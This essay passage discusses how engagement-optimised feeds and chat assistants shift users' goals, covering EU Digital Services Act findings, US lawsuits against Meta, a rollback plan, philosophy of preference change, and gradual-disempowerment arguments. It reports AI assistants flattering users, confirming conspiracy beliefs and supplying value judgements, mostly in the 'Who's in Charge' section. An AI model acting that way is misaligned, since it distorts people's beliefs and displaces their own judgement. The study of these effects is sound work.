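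OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) is close to a written statement of aim. In it, the company writes that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about "whether you leave the product having done what you came for", and that less time in the product is often a sign that the product worked. When a user asks whether to leave her boyfriend, for example, OpenAI says ChatGPT should help her think instead of giving her an answer.

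In the same statement, OpenAI says it watches whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that the product is useful. The flattering update had done well on this measure, among others. The statement names no measure of whether people had done what they came for, which is the more important part of the aim but is harder to count.

Evidence on OpenAI's practice since then is mixed. GPT-5 validated people less, which some users disliked, so the company did give up something they wanted. In October, the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that he told employees the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily active users by the end of the year. A target for daily users can lead the company to favour a more flattering model when it chooses which candidate to launch, even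 if the target isn't used as a training reward.

More use of ChatGPT isn't obviously a good sign either. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people who used it daily for a month, and the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely people may use it more, so the study doesn't prove that use harmed them, but it weakens the argument that people who come back must be benefiting.

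Withdrawing a model can also hurt people who have grown attached to it. OpenAI once brought GPT-4o back after complaints, then announced in January 2026 that it would retire the model on 13 February. Fortune (2026) reported that 0.1% of users, perhaps 100,000 people, still used it every day, and that many of them were protesting. The model may have shaped their attachment, so their protest isn't good evidence that it served them well. But their distress was real, and an operator should expect some distress whenever it removes a system that people confide in.

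### Controls in users' hands

Without waiting for the operator, a user can press "not interested", switch off personalisation, write instructions, or install software that reorders what she sees. These controls can help the people who use them, but each has a weakness that limits how much it helps everyone else.

A "not interested" button works only if the ranking gives it enough weight. Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny* reports that the European Commission, which enforces the EU's rules for large platforms, believes TikTok's algorithm gives viewing time more weight than users' express choices to see less of something. Suppose that pressing the button takes three points off similar videos, and that watching one to the end adds a point. If someone presses it and then, on a bad evening, watches three more videos about weight loss to the end, the score for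 such videos returns to what it was before she pressed the button. When the impulsive self and the deliberating self conflict, this weighting favours the impulsive self.

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, large platforms must also offer a feed that isn't personalised. Only 0.2% of TikTok's users choose it, according to a Commission official's remarks, first reported by Politico and repeated in Világgazdaság's *Nyúlüregbe ránt a TikTok* (2026). If switching to it saved each of them half an hour a night, the average saving across all users would be under four seconds a night. The figure may be low because people can't find the switch, or because the alternative is dull, since a user who wants fewer videos about dieting has to give up her cookery and football as well. As with Meta's hidden like counts, the default may matter more than users' preferences. An operator could test this by making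 the non-personalised feed the default for a random group.

Time limits have a similar weakness. The Commission found that the screen-time tools on TikTok, Facebook and Instagram are easy to dismiss. During long sessions, ChatGPT displays a message suggesting a break, and one of its two buttons is "Keep chatting". That may be the right design for an adult who has set no limit. OpenAI's announcement gives no figure for how many people stop, but the video app's operator could measure the effect of a reminder by randomising which users see it.

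Instructions in plain language are more precise. ChatGPT users can write standing instructions and choose among personalities such as "candid" and "friendly". In the video app, a user might write "No serials after eleven on work nights", which no ordinary settings menu would offer. However, an instruction doesn't change what training rewards. If the app is still scored on viewing time, it will follow her instruction but learn which stand-alone films keep her up longest. Choosing a personality raises a different problem, because someone who picks "friendly" after weeks of flattery may be asking for more flattery.

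Third-party software can avoid the operator's objective altogether. A browser extension like the one in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge could let people choose which values their feed favours. The audit of X found that its ranking amplified posts that conflicted with users' own values, so such a tool could change a feed a great deal. It is less clear how much this would help the person, because the Challenge's rankers had only small effects, and researchers rather than participants chose them. A browser extension also wouldn't change what people see in phone apps.

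### What the European Commission has asked for

An authority may correct a system when neither the operator nor the user does. The Digital Services Act places special duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires them to diligently assess the systemic risks of their services, including risks from the design of their recommender systems. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks. In 2026 the European Commission issued three sets of preliminary findings that apply these articles to the design of feeds.

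| Date | Service | What the Commission says went wrong | What it wants changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 February | TikTok | Poor assessment of infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and personalised recommendations; weak screen-time and parental tools | Infinite scroll disabled over time, effective breaks, including at night, an adapted recommender |
| 10 July | Facebook and Instagram | Much the same, including neglect of data on minors' use at night | Autoplay and infinite scroll off by default, effective breaks, a recommender less oriented to engagement |
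| 6 November | TikTok's "For You" feed | Poor assessment and mitigation of "rabbit holes" of similar videos about sadness, isolation or body image | More weight on explicit preferences, no use of viewing time as a signal, controls that are easier to find, regular testing |

Under Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act, the Commission can establish a breach by showing that a company didn't properly assess the risks or that its safeguards don't work. It doesn't have to run a large trial to prove that a feed damaged users' well-being. For example, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) criticises TikTok for disregarding how long minors use the app at night and how often people open it. Any operator has both figures in its logs, so the video app's operator could check them this week.

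The remedies are less certain than the diagnosis. Removing viewing time from the ranking would stop the system from treating an hour spent watching instead of sleeping as evidence of what a user prefers. But the ranking would then depend more on the remaining signals. If these are mostly comments and shares, TikTok could repeat Facebook's experience of 2018, when ranking by such signals rewarded outrage. Relying more on explicit preferences, as the Commission asks, would reduce that risk, and the regular testing it requests would help to detect it.

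All three sets of findings remain preliminary. Before any final decision, the companies may inspect the file and reply, and an advisory board of national regulators gives its view. A final decision can bring a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, notes that TikTok's parent company reportedly hoped for sales of up to $186 billion in 2025, which would put the limit at about $11 billion. By November the Commission had accused TikTok of breaking EU rules five times but had not fined it, according to Világgazdaság.

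TikTok rejects the findings and called those of February "categorically false and entirely meritless". Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok's recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA* reports that the company told Reuters in November that the Commission's statements were "fundamentally inaccurate" and that its users have direct control over what they see. This second reply would be more convincing if TikTok published how a feed changes after someone presses the button.

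Some lawyers have doubts too. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls the legal basis of the findings against Meta contestable and argues that strategy and symbolism explain them better. The Act's duty to reduce risks doesn't mention infinite scroll, so the Commission is inferring a rather specific design requirement from a general duty. If it succeeds, the consequences go beyond the two companies. In *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, Isola (2026) points to implications for every very large platform with a similar feed.

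The most obvious limit on this kind of correction is its speed. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) dates the start of that investigation to 16 May 2024, nearly 26 months before the findings. In that time, an operator that retrains every week would have replaced its policy about a hundred times, and the regulator would have been studying a system that no longer exists in quite that form.

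Article 40 of the same Act could make evidence quicker to find. It requires very large platforms to give regulators the data needed to monitor compliance, and to give vetted researchers data for studying systemic risks. Researchers could then compare people's explicit choices with what those people saw next, which they can't do from screenshots.

The EU's AI Act instead bans manipulation itself. Since February 2025, Article 5 has covered AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies if the technique materially distorts someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It covers techniques that distort behaviour in effect as well as those intended to, so an operator can't escape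 it by saying that nobody planned the result. But the authority has to establish both the distortion and the actual or likely harm. Autoplay at 23:50 would be hard to bring under this ban and much easier to question under a duty to assess risks.

### Damages and orders in American courts

American states have mostly relied on lawsuits, which can produce money sooner than changes to the feed. Law360's *Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids* reports that a New Mexico jury returned a $375 million verdict against Meta for hiding the full scope of the harm its apps did to mental health. On 6 August 2026, a judge added $567 million. *Court orders Meta to pay an additional $567 million in New Mexico* (Moon, 2026) reports that the judge found Meta to be a public nuisance, a legal category that covers harm to a whole community and lets a court order the nuisance removed.

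Reports are less clear about what Meta has to change than about how much it has to pay. KSL's *Meta ordered to pay $567M in New Mexico* says that the court ordered the company to change its functions as well as pay into a teen mental health fund. The blogger rawveg, in *Meta Pays 567 Million Dollars*, contends that the feed stays the same, and quotes a sentence in which the court "grants no abatement relief" on one matter. Both can be right, because a judge may order some changes and refuse others. For correction, changing the ranking matters more than the fund, because the fund could treat teenagers for years while the ranking keeps them awake.

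In the same month, Meta settled with most other states over teenagers' mental health. Common Dreams' *'Historic Day': New Mexico Judge Orders Meta to Pay $25 Billion* puts the total at $17.1 billion, citing Reuters, while Mediafax's *Amendă record. Meta, obligată să plătească statului New Mexico* gives $18 billion and adds that Meta agreed to stricter safety measures for children. Meta also faces pressure from private suits, such as *K.G.M. v. Meta*, which a young woman brought over the design of its apps. A Los Angeles jury found against Meta, which announced that it would appeal.

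California has tried to require the correction by law. SB 976, passed in 2024, bars services from showing minors a feed selected using data about them unless a parent agrees. NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, challenged the law in court as a violation of free speech.

### Whether a feed is speech

The companies object that choosing what to show, and in what order, is what a newspaper editor does, so a court that punishes the choice punishes speech. When a different New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion in October, its chief legal officer, CJ Mahoney, similarly said that the suit sought to "impose a tax on speech". But that case concerned Meta's public statements about privacy and hate speech, so it is a weaker precedent for arguments about autoplay than his phrase suggests.

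The US Supreme Court partly agreed with the companies in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). It treated a platform's ordering of posts by its own content standards as expression, but expressly left open whether the same is true of feeds that respond only to how users behave. A learned feed trained to increase viewing time is close to that second kind, since no one at the company intends to express anything by putting one video above another. Real feeds combine the two, because the same ranking uses predicted viewing time and demotes posts that the company's rules disfavour.

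The objection is much stronger against some remedies than others. An order to switch off autoplay after a bedtime the user has set leaves every video available and favours no message. An order to use explicit choices instead of viewing time is nearly as neutral. But an order to show fewer videos about sadness singles out a subject, and it could hide a recovering patient's story along with harmful material. Authorities that want their corrections upheld on appeal should therefore target the objective, defaults and controls, where a learned system's faults tend to start, before they target topics.

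### A correction plan for the video app

The operator should write its plan for correcting the system before launch and rehearse it once, because it will have to use the plan under pressure. The limits below are invented for illustration.

1. The trigger. The operator withdraws a version if the share of people who say they stopped when they wanted to is three points lower than in the holdout group. With about 2,000 answers from each group, a gap of that size just exceeds what chance usually produces. Twenty similar complaints in a day, or an objection from two of the staff who test by hand, start a review within hours even if every figure looks good.
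2. The owner. One named person may withdraw a version without calling a meeting, including on a Sunday. Her pay doesn't depend on viewing time, and anyone who wants to overrule her has to do so in writing.
3. The version to go back to. The team runs every new test on the previous version too, so that it doesn't return to a milder form of the same fault. If the previous version fails, the app falls back on the fixed neutral screen, and the company accepts the loss of whatever else had improved. Engineers keep data from the faulty period out of later training, because otherwise the next version will learn from evenings that the fault produced.
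4. The time limit. Within two hours the app stops the harmful feature with a simple switch, such as turning autoplay off for everyone. It completes the rollback within 24 hours. If nobody has found the cause after a week, the old version stays.
5. Notice to users. The next morning, and not at 23:50, the app tells people what it did, on which dates, and what it has changed. A rollback restores the software but not the user, who may have moved her bedtime to half past twelve during those days. The notice therefore lists any settings she changed in that period and offers to restore them.

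## Keeping people's goals open to revision over years

Restoring a user's old bedtime makes sense a few days after a faulty update. After three years it could be a mistake, because her life or her views may have changed. If the operator rejects every change, it holds her to the old goal even when that goal no longer fits her life, but if it accepts every change, it also accepts those its own system produced.

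Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. She may have thought it over and decided she would rather enjoy her meals. Or the assistant, trained to maximise her future satisfaction, may have spent months soothing her worries because that pleased her more than encouraging healthy habits did. Since she makes the same request and is content afterwards in either case, the operator needs some account of which changes of mind are her own.

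### Wants that adapt to circumstances

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster describes adaptive preference formation, in which people unconsciously adjust their wants to what they can get. The fox in the fable does this when he can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster distinguishes this from deliberately training oneself to want less, as the Stoics recommended, and from learning. Adapted wants tend to reverse when circumstances do, which helps tell them apart from learned ones. Someone who prefers the city or the country depending on where they currently live has probably adapted, whereas someone who has tried both and settled on one has learned something.

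A feed can lead people to think less of the options it leaves out. If a video app never offers films longer than 20 minutes, its user may come to think that she doesn't like long films. Offering them for a month would be a fair test of whether she does.

Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), describes Jayamma, who carried bricks at an Indian kiln for less than the men earned, with no prospect of promotion, and accepted this as the way things were. Nussbaum doesn't think adapting one's desires to circumstances is always bad. She once wanted to be the best opera singer in the world, and was presumably right to give that up. She distinguishes such cases using a list of capabilities, such as bodily health, that everyone should have whatever they have come to want. An operator could use such a list to set limits that satisfaction scores can't override. But someone has to decide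 what the list includes, and an app that enforced eight hours of sleep on a contented night owl would be hard to defend.

### Choosing for a person who doesn't exist yet

People's goals can also change because of new experiences rather than lowered expectations. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul considers someone deciding whether to have a child. She can't know beforehand what it will be like for her, and the experience may change what she cares about. Even if most parents say they are glad they had children, they are judging after parenthood has changed them. Paul suggests that she decide partly on whether she wants to find out who she would become. A system that could predict her later satisfaction very accurately still couldn't settle whether she should have a child.

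Krister Bykvist's article "Prudence for Changing Selves" (2006) starts from an awkward case, a person who would prefer to be single if she married and married if she stayed single. Bykvist argues that she should consider how she would feel about each life while leading it, and ignore how she would regard the life she didn't lead. Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), instead treats a person's past, present and future selves rather like members of a group. The value of an option $a$ is a weighted average,

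$$U(a) = \sum_i w_i\,u_i(a),$$

where $u_i(a)$ is the value that self $i$ puts on the option and $w_i$ is that self's weight. Past selves can have some weight too, for instance because they made sacrifices for a goal. Pettigrew leaves people a good deal of freedom in choosing the weights.

Both proposals are meant for someone choosing her own future, and they become riskier when a system chooses for her. Suppose the system gives equal weight to her present and future selves. If it leaves her alone, both rate the result at 6. If it changes her, her present self rates the result at 3 and the person she becomes rates it at 10. The average is 6.5, which is higher than 6, so the system should change her. She might reasonably make that choice for herself, but a company that profits from the change has no standing to make it for her, and it can create as many satisfied future selves as it likes.

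In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, Nora Ammann argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. The second requirement rules out a system that keeps people's values as it found them. For Ammann, legitimacy depends largely on how far the person directs the change and can slow, stop or redirect it. She compares three people who come to love jazz. Daniel suspects he is missing something and spends weeks listening until he hears it. Elsa joins a cult that reveres jazz and uses coercive persuasion on its members. Finley watches the jazz videos that a recommender plays and becomes obsessed. Ammann finds Daniel's change legitimate, Elsa's illegitimate and Finley's unclear. Most changes that learned systems make to people's tastes probably resemble Finley's.

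### A student, a gambler and a convert

These accounts suggest five questions about any change of goals.

1. Did the person have a reason of her own to begin, even a vague one?
2. Could she have stopped along the way at a bearable cost?
3. Does the new goal survive when she has real alternatives again?
4. Would she keep it if she knew how she came by it, including who profited?
5. Does she still have what she would need to change again, such as money, health and people outside?

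Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) discusses a student who takes a music class because she suspects that classical music has more value than she can yet appreciate. She can be compared with a man who installed a betting app for one football final and now plays its slot machines every night, and with a woman who joined a strict religious community after a friend invited her.

| Question | Music student | Gambler | Convert |
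|---|---|---|---|
| Own reason to begin | Yes, a suspicion that she is missing something | Yes, but only for one match | Probably, if she was already searching |
| Able to stop | Yes, she can drop the class | Less and less | Depends on whether leaving would cost her her family |
| Survives alternatives | Probably | Often not, once he is away from his phone | Unknown until she spends time outside |
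| Survives knowing its history | Yes, she chose the class for this purpose | Doubtful, if he learns how the app timed its offers | Depends on whether the friend was following a recruiter's script |
| Able to change again | Yes | Debts make it harder | Depends on whether she kept her savings and old friends |

The student passes even though her former self would have found her new evenings dull, because none of the questions gives the earlier self a veto. The gambler agreed to everything at the start, but that is evidently not enough to pass. The convert's case stays open, rightly I think, because the answers depend on facts about her community and not on whether its religion is true, so the answers could differ for two converts to the same faith.

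The second question needs an exception for people who knowingly choose to give up their ability to turn back, as a gambler does when he locks himself out of his account for a year. That loss shouldn't count against the change.

A person who has changed also answers these questions with her changed judgement, which is a familiar difficulty. It affects the fourth question most. Outsiders can check much of the second and fifth, for instance by counting how many people leave and tracking what happens to them.

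### A feed that always fits

A small model shows how a system could change someone's taste considerably while every weekly check looked good. Let $x_t$ be the share of videos on one topic, say true crime, that a user would choose for herself in week $t$. The feed shows 10 percentage points more than that, perhaps because such videos earn slightly more viewing time. Her taste then moves 5% of the way towards what she sees:

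$$x_{t+1} = x_t + 0.05\,\big[(x_t + 10) - x_t\big] = x_t + 0.5$$

A shift of half a percentage point a week is too small to notice, but it adds up to 26 points over 52 weeks, so a person who wanted 50% of her feed to be true crime comes to want 76%. By week 80 she wants 90%, and the feed shows only true crime.

Now suppose the operator retrains its model of her every week. The model's estimate of her taste is right each time, and a week-old estimate is wrong by only half a point. By the operator's figures, the feed fits her perfectly all year. Only an estimate kept from January would show that her taste had changed, and it wouldn't show whether the change was her own.

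The 5% figure is invented, and real tastes may change far more slowly. The model also leaves out other influences in her life, such as friends, books and work. If these pulled her taste 5% of the way back towards 50% each week, it would settle at 60%. A feed therefore changes people's tastes most when they have little else to pull them back.

A holdout group can separate the feed's effect from other causes. Suppose the operator gives a random group a neutral feed that always shows 50% true crime, and a famous trial raises everyone's interest by 4 points. After a year the holdout group is at 54% and the others are at 80%, so the feed accounts for 26 points. A longer comparison needs far fewer people. If tastes vary between people with a standard deviation of 20 points, then by the usual formula the operator needs about 1,600 people per group to detect the 2-point gap after four weeks, but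 only about ten per group after a year.

If the holdout group stays on last year's version of the same feed, and that version also showed 10 points too much, both groups drift together and the comparison can't detect the drift. Effects that spread through other users and video producers also make the comparison less accurate, as they do in shorter tests. The 26 points are only a quantity and can't show whether a user resembles the music student or the gambler, so the operator still has to ask her the five questions.

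### Evidence for lock-in through chat assistants

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies a similar loop between people and language models, in which models learn from what people write, people learn from the models, and the next models learn from those people. The paper uses "lock-in" to mean that a set of beliefs becomes dominant and persistent across a population, which is broader than the lock-in that a fixed objective can cause for one user.

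Their mathematical model has one AI adviser and $N-1$ people who are all trying to estimate the same number. Everyone keeps collecting honest but noisy measurements. The AI combines people's beliefs and reports the result back, giving each person's belief a weight of $\lambda_1$. Each person gives the AI's report a weight of $\lambda_2$ and treats it as independent evidence, although it already contains her own earlier opinion. She therefore counts that opinion twice, and the AI then learns from the result. The outcome depends on

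$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2.$$

At 1 or below, beliefs converge on the truth, but above 1 the group becomes certain of a false value. This happens because each trip round the loop multiplies the group's confidence by more than one, so confidence grows exponentially while real evidence arrives at a steady rate. Early errors become fixed before later measurements can correct them. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough to cause this.

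Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows, so that threshold may be less alarming than it looks. The model also assumes that the AI learns only from its users and that nobody ever notices it echoing their opinions. Because the model concerns a quantity with a correct value, which goals lack, its result suggests at most that people might become more alike in their goals and more certain of them than their own experience warrants.

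Qiu and colleagues then simulated the process with 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, debating four topics from a Reddit forum. In each round, the same model acted as an "authority" and summarised everyone's views, and the agents then updated theirs. On every topic, the agents' views ended near one extreme. On whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg should have retired from the US Supreme Court earlier, the agents started in two camps, and after 200 rounds nearly all were in one. This shows that the loop can work in words as well as numbers. The simulation is weak evidence about people, since the agents were told how far to trust the authority and received no new facts.

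The real data come from WildChat, about 838,000 conversations on a site offering access to ChatGPT. Qiu and colleagues measured the variety of concepts about morality, politics and religion in users' messages. The trend in variety turned downward at all three dates when the site switched to a newer GPT version. Over the whole period, though, variety fell among messages to GPT-4 and rose among those to GPT-3.5. For the heaviest 1% of users, new versions appeared to reduce variety on all six measures, but only two results were statistically significant.

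Qiu and colleagues say they don't know why the drops occurred, and call the evidence early. People might have brought different tasks to a new version. What someone types into a chatbot is also a poor record of what she values. A randomised experiment could give better evidence, and Qiu and colleagues suggest companies with their own chatbots are in the best position to run one.

### Handing over judgement, one conversation at a time

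*Who's in Charge* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides larger and more recent evidence. The researchers used AI classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, all from one week in December 2025, for three ways a conversation could disempower someone: distorting her picture of reality, replacing her value judgements, or taking over actions that ought to express her values. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic.

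| Finding | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs about reality | 0.076% |
| Signs that a user had actually adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against her own values | 0.018% |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, conversations about relationships and lifestyle | about 8% |
| The same, conversations about software | under 1% |

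In some conversations, the assistant confirmed a user's belief that they were the target of a conspiracy. In others, it called a partner "toxic", or wrote every message in a courtship, including the emojis, and specified how many hours to wait. Some users sent messages the assistant had written and regretted it at once, saying things like "it wasn't me", but those who adopted false beliefs mostly had no regrets.

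Sharma and colleagues found that these users generally asked directly for the moral verdicts they got and seldom pushed back. They acknowledge that asking for advice isn't in itself a loss of autonomy, and a friend might also say that a partner is toxic. It becomes a problem when someone repeatedly takes her goals from the adviser, because her later circumstances then reflect the adviser's judgement and give her fewer chances to discover her own.

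User ratings don't reveal the problem. In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions got a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. So did conversations in which users had adopted false beliefs. Ratings fell below average only where users had acted on the advice or taken on its value judgements, and these users often expressed regret. Sharma and colleagues also tested a model that Anthropic uses to score answers during training. Although users seemed to favour disempowering answers, selecting answers by the model's scores neither raised nor lowered the rate of such answers by much.

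In the rated sample, disempowering potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025. The rise roughly coincided with the release of new Claude models, but it was gradual, and the people who give ratings may have changed. For example, as models make fewer plain mistakes, personal conversations could make up a larger share of rated conversations.

The rates call for some caution. The classifiers came within one severity level of human raters over 95% of the time, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale. A more serious problem for questions about years is that the study examines each conversation separately, so its data can't distinguish many people who each had one bad conversation from a few who had hundreds. Someone with ten conversations a week would have about a one in three chance of at least one severe case in a year if such cases were spread evenly,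 which they surely are not.

### Losing skills

People may also find it harder to revise their goals if they have lost the skills to act without help. Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave Turkish school students a chatbot for maths practice. Compared with students who had no chatbot, those with a plain version did 48% better in practice but 17% worse in a later exam without it. A version that gave teacher-designed hints largely avoided the loss. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had begun to use AI in colonoscopies. The share of colonoscopies without AI in which doctors found precancerous growths fell from 28.4% before AI was introduced to 22.4% afterwards. The comparison was not randomised, so other changes at the centres may have contributed.

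Sharma and colleagues point out that losing a skill doesn't always disempower people. Few people with satellite navigation suffer because they can't steer by the stars. The loss matters when a person needs the skill to understand her situation, sense what matters to her or act on it. By that standard, missing a growth on a screen is a medical problem, but a person who no longer notices that she is tired at 23:50 could find it harder to decide on a bedtime. The two experiments covered weeks or months of narrow tasks, so they provide little evidence about whether years of help weaken the ability to decide what one wants.

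### When institutions no longer need people

A society's institutions could also stop following people's goals without any one system failing. Jan Kulveit and colleagues made the best-known case for this in 2025, calling it "gradual disempowerment". Markets, cultures and governments serve people partly because they can't run without them. Firms need workers, states need officials and taxpayers, and ideas spread only if people repeat them. As AI takes over these roles, institutions need people less. Each replacement may be reasonable, because the AI does the job better or more cheaply, but each also removes someone who could have objected or gone on strike.

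Television could go this way if studios used AI to write serials that feeds rank highly, advertisers used it to choose which serials to fund, and a regulator used it to summarise from viewing records what the public wants. Each system would be doing what its operator asked, but nobody would have consulted the viewers.

Sharma and colleagues suggest an intermediate stage in which people working with AI outcompete people working alone. If the AI replaces some of its partners' value judgements, the winning work will reflect human values less well, even though a human signs it.

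Tom Davidson's post *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts part of this argument. It agrees that cultures have so far had to keep people productive, and therefore alive, and that this constraint would disappear if AI made human labour obsolete. But Davidson thinks the convincing versions of the argument depend either on AI systems that don't do what their developers want or on a few people gaining power over the rest. If neither happens, the people who own the AI systems could notice that things were going badly and tell the systems to do something else.

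Defenders of the argument answer that people can keep formal control after losing real control. The British tax office still collects revenue in the king's name, but the king has no say in how the government spends it. Critics object that kings lost their powers through revolts and the threat of revolts, which everybody noticed, and the critics do seem to be right about the history. The defenders have a stronger case about what people want. Owners' orders depend on what they want, and much of what they want comes from the culture around them. If AI systems produce most of that culture, people might keep their property and votes but use them for goals that no longer originate with people.

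Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, objects that such scenarios contain only feedback that makes matters worse. In them, society slides towards disaster without serious opposition, whereas real people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back. People may even act before an expected change arrives, as when depositors ruin a sound bank by withdrawing their money because they expect it to fail. Jedlička therefore expects reversals and sudden conflicts rather than a smooth decline. The European findings against feeds and the American lawsuits are early examples of such resistance.

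Still, people resist only when they want something different from what they have. Jayamma, for example, didn't strike. Attachment, another of the forces Jedlička lists, can even lead people to defend a system, as when users protested against the retirement of GPT-4o. The argument for gradual disempowerment describes a possible mechanism without estimating its speed, so it can't support a forecast, but it is a reason to want safeguards that work even when every product passes its own tests.

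### What each safeguard protects, and at what cost

| Safeguard | What it protects | What it costs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking again outside the system | Answers that the product's wording and timing haven't shaped | Staff time, users' patience, some privacy | Her taste may already have moved |
| Expiry dates for objectives | The chance to drop a goal she has outgrown | Lapses that hurt people who still want the goal | Renewal by default turns it into a formality |
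| Variety of designers | Exposure to systems with different leanings | Duplicated work, less data for each | Rivals trained on the same signal lean the same way |
| Easy exit | The ability to leave and take her records along | Revenue, and work on making records portable | People who are content don't use it |
| Periods without the system | Skills, and evidence of what she wants without it | Some worse evenings; real danger with medical products | Too short a break shows only that she misses the product |

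Expiry dates involve a trade-off, as the true-crime example shows. Suppose the feed asks the user what share of true crime she wants, instead of estimating her taste, and aims 10 points above her last answer until it asks again. She always answers honestly with her taste at that moment.

| How often the feed asks | Her taste after a year |
|---|---|
| Every week | 76% |
| Every quarter | 69% |
| Every half-year | 65% |
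| Once a year | 59% |

Asking her more often keeps the setting closer to her current interests, including any changes the feed has caused. Asking once a year limits that drift, but if she has taken up the subject by herself, she may wait months for the feed to reflect it. Both problems can be avoided by letting her change the setting whenever she likes and forbidding the system to infer a change from her viewing. Removing the extra 10 points would be better still, if the operator knows about them.

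A goal should lapse unless its owner renews it, because almost all goals would continue if inaction counted as renewal. But a lock that someone sets against their own impulses should stay in place until they remove it, with a delay between the request and the removal. If a gambler's lock expired without notice on a Saturday night, he could bet on impulse, to the betting company's benefit.

Using several feeds protects people only if the systems designing them differ. If the user splits her time evenly between this feed and one that shows true crime 10 points less than her taste, their effects on her cancel out. She still reaches 76% if both feeds train on viewing time and show 10 points more. Personalisation doesn't replace this variety, because fitting a model to each user, as Qiu and colleagues observe, replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones.

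Easy exit requires little effort from users and helps those who are already unhappy the most. It won't help the people in Sharma's data who had adopted false beliefs and were grateful for them. Time away from the feed helps more people, if they have agreed to it beforehand. If the feed pauses for one week in four, and the user's taste doesn't change during the pause, the year's drift falls from 26 points to 19.5. A month without the feed is also a way to apply Elster's test, since a taste that fades when the feed stops was probably an adaptation to it.

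The video app could do this once a year. The bedtime lapses on a date the user chose when she set it, and for the four weeks before that she gets the neutral screen, unless she declines. Then someone outside the product team asks her, by letter or in a short daytime call, what she wants her evenings to be like, and shows her the old bedtime only after she has answered. If she now works nights, she might choose eight in the morning. If she wants no bedtime, the operator deletes the goal and stops asking.
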